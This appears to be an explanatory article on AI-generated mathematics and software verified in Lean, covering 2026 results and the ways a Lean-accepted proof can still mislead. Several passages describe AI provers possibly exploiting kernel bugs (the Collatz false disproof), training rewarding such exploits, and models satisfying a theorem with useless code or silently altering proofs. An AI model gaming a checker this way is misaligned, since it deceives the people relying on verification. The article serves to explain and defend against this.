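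Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its proofs. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though people had to translate the problems into Lean first and some solutions took days. By January 2026, according to the timeline on Lean's website, a system named AxiomProver had solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and people working with AI had proved and formalized answers to previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

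### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the proof in 1995. It is 129 pages long, much longer than the solution to a competition problem, and draws on several other deep theorems. Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had started a project to write the proof in Lean in 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years.

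Their first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform built with help from DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. Prove2Me stores a project as a graph. Each node holds one theorem's statement, plus its proof once Lean has accepted it, and the links record which theorems depend on which. Agents consult the graph to decide what to prove next. Statements and proofs are in separate files, so Lean has less to recompile when a proof changes. Each statement also has a plain English description, which helps agents find an existing theorem instead of proving it again.

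Lean doesn't flag false goals, so the agents usually reviewed one another's statements for errors before trying to prove them. These reviews caught several false statements early, according to Anthropic's log of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. On the third day, one agent based a plan on the claim that the coefficients of certain series have bounded denominators. A second agent objected, and the first dropped the plan after working through an example that confirmed the objection. On the fourth day, an agent was checking a lemma that another had expected to take a few days. It found that the lemma depended on Ribet's theorem, a much deeper result that the project had estimated would take months of work.

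Other estimates were far too pessimistic. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the proof of a theorem of Barry Mazur would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

The finished proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, with 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines of code. The agents wrote about six billion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 200,000 for each theorem, so most of their output was reasoning and discarded attempts. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities, although the agents adapted 106 files from earlier projects.

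At this length, it is essential to check every step. An author who gets each theorem right 99.9% of the time has about a one in seven trillion chance of getting all 29,511 right in one pass, but needs only about 30 extra attempts if Lean checks each one. The agents were surely less accurate than that, and the log contains many of their mistakes, but Lean would have rejected any proof that contained a mistake.

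### The falling cost of formal proof

In 2005, the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour week. Hales led the effort to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. The formalization took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines of code.

In March 2026, the company Math Inc. formalized a related theorem on the densest packing of spheres in 24-dimensional space. Its AI generated about as many lines of code as the Kepler project, and the company announced the result only about a week after announcing the 8-dimensional case. Pruning later cut the code to about 200,000 lines. The two proofs are too different for an exact comparison, but the change is clearly large. It was also sudden, since only six months earlier, when Math Inc. formalized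 the prime number theorem, people had to give the AI further guidance whenever it got stuck.

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) gives another estimate of the saving, based on OpenAI's formalization of a 166-page research paper in 17 hours. Cook assumed that a research page takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, calculated that the whole paper would take 132,800 hours of human labour, and concluded that the cost had fallen by four orders of magnitude. The factor of 20 is a guess. The 17 hours are elapsed time on an unknown number of machines, so the calculation shows how much faster the work has become, but not what the computing cost.

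People without a laboratory's budget can also formalize proofs. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes formalizing two joint papers within a month of first trying in February 2026. More than a dozen colleagues have since done the same. Taylor, who had taken about ten hours of Lean classes, lets a model write the code and checks that the definitions and statements are the intended ones. A long paper on differential equations typically has five or six parts that must fit together, and formalizing each part as it is finished lets Taylor take more risks with the next.

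Most of this code is too rough to join Mathlib. In Tau Ceti, a project described on Lean's website, people decide which mathematics to cover, AI models write and review the code, and the kernel checks it. The aim is a library that others can build on.

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

Fermat's Last Theorem already had a trusted proof, but the next two results were new. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that such a flow can develop a singularity, or "blow up", in finite time. Its proof covers a fluid with an outside force acting on it.

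OpenAI used 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). The agents reached the proof after about 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours on the Lean version. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had tried its system on every open Millennium problem. Such a wide search risks little beyond the computing cost, because a checker as strict as Lean keeps people from mistaking a failed attempt for a proof.

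On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it gives a close estimate of the number of primes up to a given size. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no written paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

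Nobody could have read it in a day, but the reviewers only needed to understand the statement, which was already in Mathlib because of the work that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2, unless *s* is 1 or a negative even integer. The exception for 1 is there because a Lean function must return a value everywhere, even at 1, where the zeta function has none.

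The rest of the checking was automated. Dozens of people compiled the code. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms and that every Mathlib file was identical to the official copy, so nobody had changed a definition there. The proof was then exported to a file of about 62 gigabytes, which independent checkers could read without running any of the author's code. One checker, nanoda, accepted it in 28 minutes. Another, Breitner's con-leche, took just over three minutes and comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false result. A third, lean4lean, falsely rejected five files because they exceeded its default limit on computing steps, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit and reran it.

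The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that both the theorem's statement and its proof were correct.

Human checking is much slower. Wiles first presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Several mathematicians had worked on it for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took a year to repair. A closer comparison came on the day of Alpöge's release, when the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

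A strict checker matters most when wrong proofs greatly outnumber right ones. A prize offered in 1908 for proving Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. A referee who accepted one in a hundred incorrect proofs would have passed about six of them, while Lean would have passed none. AI can now produce plausible proofs far faster than amateurs did in 1908.

### Valid is not the same as understood

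In September 2026, before the Riemann proof appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to the way AI companies were using mathematics. Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for the real aim, conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, because a person needed those ideas to find it. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that if many results are announced in a rush, nobody will have the time or motive to do this work.

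In the terms used for other checkers, this is a complaint about a proxy. Lean is almost perfect at testing whether a theorem follows from the axioms, but it doesn't test whether the proof teaches anybody anything. That is enough for some users. An engineer, for example, can rely on a theorem about an algorithm without knowing why it is true. But few people need a Navier–Stokes solution for this kind of use. In a post on September 3, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, so a theoretical answer would not radically change those simulations. The problem was valuable mainly for the advances that work on it might produce, and Tao feared that a largely AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of such advances.

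Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, for example, even though its proof spans thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any one of them can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks that whole communities may have to interpret AI proofs together. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks one person must be able to understand a whole proof, but a weaker answer to the declaration, which is about whether the community will have enough time and willing people to interpret the proofs.

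Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, told The Next Web (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*) that Claude's proof adds nothing new to mathematics, though it shows a great deal about formalization. This is hardly a criticism, since people already understood Wiles's argument. The Riemann proof is the harder test. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A human-readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first. A proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up without an outside force, which still needed a proper write-up, came second, and the Riemann proof came last.

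Work on understanding the Riemann proof began at once. By November 22, Rubinstein had posted a 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and a more readable version in about 300,000. Rubinstein ran the shorter version through six kernels, and all of them had accepted it by the next day. Simplifying a proof this long by hand would risk introducing an error with every cut, but Lean can check each new version in hours.

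## What can still be wrong when Lean accepts a proof?

A reader who relies on a Lean proof has to trust, or check, the statement, the definitions and axioms beneath it, the build (compiling the code) and the kernel. Kevin Buzzard, whose project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem was overtaken by Claude, explains how to check them in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). He recommends asking whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. A program can answer the last three questions, but the first needs someone who understands the mathematics.

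### The statement

Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. With the letters changed, it is:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, the statement is that if *x*, *y*, *z* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is greater than 2, then *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* does not equal *zⁿ*. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile, but no proof of it will compile. Requiring *x* and *y* to be greater than zero fixes the mistake.

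Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to exclude zero but types `x < 0` instead of `0 < x`. No natural number is less than zero, so the statement covers no cases and has a very short proof. Lean correctly accepts that proof, but the proof establishes nothing about Fermat's equation.

Experts check Mathlib's definitions carefully, so a statement that uses only those definitions, such as the Riemann hypothesis, is fairly easy to check. Statements that need definitions from outside Mathlib take far more reading. For example, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

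The Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced in 2026, has the same problem. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem is that each one belongs to a known family or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The file that contains the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, the AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups. When Buzzard wrote the guide, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

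Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would then be false and have no proof. The argument doesn't cover a definition so loose that it admits every group, which would make the theorem trivial, so somebody has to read the definitions to rule that out.

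### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result in Buzzard's view but not the conjecture.

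OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some formalizations were finished. A casual reader could still be misled. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists many of the results and puts a "Lean" badge on each group that has a formalization, but the badge doesn't show whether the code proves the main theorem or only a corollary. It also quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean code "could have issues".

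A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected a proof with that error, but the withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with code are safer. All three resulted from one mistake, and because 55% of the papers had no code, a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have been in one without code.

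Buzzard has no reason to think that the Lean code in the release will fail any of the four tests, but for many of the papers, nobody had yet run all four.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects to treating such problems as solved on the day of release. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he accepts theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because a mathematician knows a result only after studying it and becoming convinced. He is right, but mathematicians also appeal to authority when they cite published theorems without reading the proofs. With Lean, anyone with a large enough computer can at least test the result.

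Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if the written claim about it is wrong. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website used Buzzard's questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

### Definitions and axioms

A Lean function has to return a value for every input, even where mathematicians would say there is none. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this can give a meaningless definition a meaning. In their example, slightly simplified, a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers, then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

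No such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution, so *r* doesn't exist either. But the Lean function that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the identity as a true theorem about the number 1, which the textbook doesn't mention.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every definition of this kind, whether the number exists. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not do it. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. This holds for a translator that must handle every possible text, but in practice a translator doesn't need to. It can leave *n* undefined until it has a proof that *n* exists, though it will then reject some good definitions.

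In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but Lean users who read the code criticized it harshly. Jack McCarthy looked at one book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, and he could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved from an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib. Lean checked the proofs reliably, but Meta relied mostly on other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful to the textbooks, and those checks were unreliable.

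If a theorem in the Mathlib library has a misleading name or description, later proofs that use it remain valid, because Lean uses only what the theorem actually states. Bastounis and colleagues therefore overstate the risk for theorems when they warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate every later result that builds on it. A wrong definition does more damage, because every theorem that uses it is then about the wrong thing.

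The axioms are easier to check because one command lists them, but the list can change even when nobody edits the proof. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem that means the same thing in Lean 4.35.0 and Lean 4.36.0 but uses two axioms in the first and three in the second. Lean 4.36.0 finds a different proof of a fact that the theorem needs, and that proof uses the axiom of choice.

A more fundamental worry is that Lean's axioms and rules might contradict one another. To reassure mathematicians used to set theory, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms. These axioms say that *inaccessible cardinals* exist, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist.

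Lean and set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements in second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about natural numbers and sets of them (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026, *Reflections on Trusting Lean*). A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean a contradiction in this set theory, which logicians have studied for decades. This doesn't prove that Lean is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system this strong can prove its own consistency, so any proof of Lean's consistency has to assume something at least as doubtful.

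### The build

Someone also has to compile the code, which can be hard when there are millions of lines. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. Compiling a Lean file can run any program its author put there, so AI-written code could in theory delete all of a user's files. The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* explains that Lean's *metaprogramming* lets authors invent their own notation and write the code that interprets it. This is convenient for mathematicians, but it means even the line that states a theorem may not do what it appears to do.

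In everyday use, two blue check marks beside a theorem show that Lean has accepted it. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) got those marks for a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The cause was a bug in a low-level Lean function that extracts pieces of text, which failed when given an extremely large position. The kernel's rules were not at fault. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, which affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1.

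In *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of The Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers recommend different checks for *honest* and *malicious* proofs. A proof is honest if its author is trying to write a valid one, and malicious if its code is written to mislead. The developers consider the check marks enough for honest proofs. They class AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious, regardless of intent, and recommend checking them with a program called Comparator.

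De Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes Comparator as a judge. Someone writes a challenge file with `sorry` in place of each missing piece, such as a number called `large` and a proof that it is greater than 37. A solver might supply 38 and a proof that 37 < 38. Because the challenge is in a separate file, the solver cannot change it to make the problem easier, but the person who writes the challenge can still state the problem incorrectly.

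### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The most serious failure of 2026 was in the kernel itself. The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The procedure then repeats with each result. The conjecture is that this always reaches 1, and nobody has found a starting number for which it doesn't.

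On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. But the disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the problem to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types.

An author defines an *inductive type* by listing every way to build a value of it. For example, a natural number is either zero or one more than another natural number. An inductive type is *nested* if its definition puts the type inside another type. A family tree can be defined as a person and a list of family trees, so "family tree" appears inside the type "list". The kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type, here one for lists of family trees.

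The outer type can have parameters, such as the type of a list's entries in "List". A type can also have a parameter that none of its values use. The kernel dropped any unused parameter when it generated the auxiliary type, so it never checked that the expression supplied for that parameter had the right type. Someone could put an invalid expression there and use it to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, which should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so the same method could "prove" both the Collatz conjecture and its negation.

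Lean's ordinary front end, which prepares code for the kernel, checks these expressions and would have caught the bad one. The disproof avoided this check by using metaprogramming to send the definition straight to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the place that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. Some Lean expressions extract one component from a structure, such as the first number of a pair, and nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type in these expressions. This bug let the invalid expression in the disproof through. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, but the check on the disproof used an older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

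On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

A second checker makes it harder to get a wrong proof accepted, but multiplying the two checkers' error rates doesn't show how much harder. If each accepts one wrong proof in ten thousand and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred million. That figure can be badly wrong, because an author who is looking for bugs, or an AI model that is good at finding them, can combine a bug from each checker in a single proof, as the Collatz disproof did. De Moura replies, correctly, that independent checking still works, because fooling both programs took two separate bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

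### More kernels, and kernels with proofs

Lean's developers responded by making independent checks easier to run. The version released in October includes a command, `lake check`, that exports a proof and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The option `--paranoid` also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, along with another copy of the official kernel designed to stop if its memory becomes corrupted. An ordinary copy might silently give a wrong answer in that case.

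Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied that part of the design. Con-leche is another independent checker, but it also comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof in Lean under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a set of definitions and theorems, they have a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets in which they all hold. No set theory model can make `False` true, so a programming mistake like the one behind the Collatz disproof cannot make con-leche accept a proof of `False`. Con-leche is still fast, checking the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

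The consistency proof still makes several assumptions, including that the set theory behind the model is consistent and that the official Lean kernel was right to accept the proof. The second assumption is awkward because con-leche exists because people found bugs in that kernel. A kernel bug would matter here only if con-leche were unsound and the bug had also caused the kernel to wrongly accept con-leche's consistency proof, which seems unlikely but is possible.

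The proof is also about con-leche's source code, while the computer runs a compiled version. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime (the supporting code that every Lean program uses) could therefore still cause a wrong result. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust, reduces this risk. It comes with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers, so a proof that passes both checkers is probably safe from this kind of error.

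None of these kernels can check whether a theorem's statement is the one its author intended. Very large proofs are another difficulty. One project has passed 50 million lines and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion, but de Moura says the current way of running external kernels will not scale that far.

People also disagree about whether an AI prover would exploit a kernel bug without being asked. De Moura warns in his slides that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut". Breitner calls the concern theoretical. He has seen no agent try to exploit Lean bugs unprompted, only publicity stunts staged to look like sneaky behaviour. This is reassuring about the agents people use now, but if a model in training stumbled on a kernel bug, training would reward the exploit just as it rewards a real proof, so developers have good reason to fix the bugs first.

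### Does the kernel do too much?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, blames the Collatz episode on Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he argues that Lean should derive inductive types from something simpler instead of building them into its kernel. Isabelle constructs recursive types and functions outside the kernel from a few basic principles. This is tedious for the developers, but a mistake in the construction cannot introduce a contradiction.

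Paulson also objects to storing proofs as terms for other programs to recheck. Robin Milner invented a design about half a century ago in which the programming language guarantees that only the rules of inference can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof. Stored proofs take a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. He recommends HOL Light, its verified version Candle, or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, but admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

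Evidence against the second objection came within days. Lean's developers, with help from Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to look for other bugs in the official kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them, which shows that a second checker can catch what the first one misses. Paulson may still be right that no independent checker has exposed a published false proof, since these bugs came from a deliberate search. Stored proofs also let people recheck the Riemann proof without running Alpöge's code, which matters more when the author is an AI model.

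Some people suggested removing metaprogramming, since the Collatz disproof needed it. De Moura considers this misguided because an attacker could bypass the front end in other ways, such as by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions by itself.

Paulson's first objection is stronger. Breitner wrote a tool, with Claude's help, that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the results follow the expected rules. This is close to the tedious work that Paulson recommends, and it suggests that Lean's kernel could have assumed much less than it does. Breitner still thinks critics have exaggerated the problem with nested inductive types, because the theory behind them always seemed plausible and only the bookkeeping is messy.

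### The theorem and the paper beside it

The main complaint in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* is that an AI model can silently repair or replace the argument when it translates a written proof into Lean, so Lean may accept the translation even if the original is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean verified a true theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

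If the written proof contains a mistake, the model has to depart from it to get its Lean code to compile. Even if the Lean proof were translated back into English, somebody would still have to check that translation.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such departures in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation whose solution depends on an input function. It bounds the solution's derivatives up to order *m* using the input's derivatives up to order *m* + 4, but the closest Lean theorem requires derivatives up to order *m* + 5. Both arguments require an infinite sum to converge. The sum's terms shrink with the third power of the frequency in the paper and the fourth power in Lean, and the faster decay requires another derivative.

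The second departure is in a proof that two solutions with certain properties must be the same. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean version of the bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and it follows from a different series of inequalities.

Neither departure affects the theorem. The input function in the lemma has derivatives of every order, so the Lean proof can use one more derivative, and Lean accepted the complete argument with the Lean proof's own versions of both bounds. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They object here only to treating the Lean code as a check on the paper. A kernel bug or a wrong definition is more serious, because it can leave people mistaken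 about the theorem itself.

The written proof still matters, because other mathematicians will learn from it and reuse its lemmas. Anyone who uses the lemma with *m* + 4 in another paper relies on a bound that Lean has not checked. They need to verify the written argument themselves or settle for *m* + 5.

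## Can proofs and tests make AI-written software reliable?

Lean can check theorems about programs as well as mathematics, because it is also a programming language. A proof can guarantee that a program gives the right result on every input, which no amount of testing can do. But the guarantee covers only the behaviour the theorem describes. An AI model can write a useless program that still satisfies the theorem by exploiting whatever the theorem leaves out.

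### What each check establishes

Consider a program that compresses files and later restores them. Its users need every file to come back unchanged. Programmers have five main ways to check it, from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What a pass establishes | A bug it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | The code is a valid program | The program always returns an empty file |
| Type checking | The program takes bytes and returns bytes | They are the wrong bytes |
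| Tests on chosen inputs | The chosen files come back unchanged | Some other file comes back damaged |
| Comparison with a reference program | Both programs agree on every file tried | Both make the same mistake |
| Proof | Every file the theorem covers comes back unchanged | Compressing a file takes an hour |

A 100-byte file can have about 10^240 different contents, so tests cover almost none of them. Tests still catch many bugs, because a typical bug affects many inputs.

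Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses both proofs and tests to check Cedar, a language in which companies write rules about who may access what. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved, for example, that the model denies a request if any rule forbids it. Customers use a separate version written in Rust, which is about ten times as long and which the proofs don't cover. AWS therefore runs both versions on about 100 million random tests every night and compares the answers, according to a 2026 talk by de Moura. At the speeds given in the talk, this takes about 20 minutes of computing.

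### The lean-zip theorem

In early 2026, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organization that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes the steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, called lean-zip, ran zlib's existing tests on it and then proved theorems about it. With shorter names, the main theorem is:

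```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1073741824) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any sequence of bytes, and `level` is a number from 0 to 255 that sets the strength of the compression. The assumption `small` limits the data to about a gigabyte. The last line states that decompressing the compressed data succeeds (`.ok`) and returns the original. The size limit comes from Claude's proof, not from zlib. The proof used "fuel", a counter that caps the number of steps, and the limit ensures that the counter doesn't run out.

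The theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, so a program that copied the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. It also doesn't require that other programs be able to read the compressed files. Users have to rely on tests for both properties.

AI agents later optimized lean-zip, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change, so nobody had to inspect every new version for damage to the data. Speed and memory use need separate measurements. Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds in one benchmark, while a Rust program took 5.77 seconds. Some other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

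The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed. Files from the internet may be damaged or malicious. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for such files by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. A Claude agent that had not been told about the proofs ran nearly 106 million tests in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the Lean code, whereas zlib has had such errors for decades.

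The agent did find two bugs elsewhere. A tiny ZIP file whose header gave a vastly inflated size triggered each one. No proofs covered the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, and that part used the size without checking it, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum exceeds that limit and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and can write far past them, overwriting other data. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

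kirancodes.me compares these results with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Testers found no bugs in the optimization steps that the proof covered, but they did find some in the front end, which it didn't cover.

### Why so little software has a proof

Lean-zip surprised Lean's own developers, because proofs about software used to take enormous effort. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. By 2009, proving its 8,700 lines of C correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

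Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that, for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Users also bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have even less reason to pay for a proof. Kleppmann expects AI to change this by making proofs much cheaper.

The effort needed to verify software has already fallen sharply. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchains. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that rejects unsafe references to data. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. That is about 1,400 lines a day, compared with roughly 45 per person per day for seL4. The comparison is crude because the two projects used different proof assistants and AI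 models often write longer proofs than necessary. Sergey also had to supply the new proof strategies, while Claude handled the routine cases and repairs.

In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI write distributed systems and their proofs together. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and a bug may appear only when the messages arrive in one rare order. Tests can easily miss that order, but a proof covers every order. The method builds the code and proof piece by piece, learns from failed attempts and measures speed. The resulting programs ran up to three times as fast as published verified systems.

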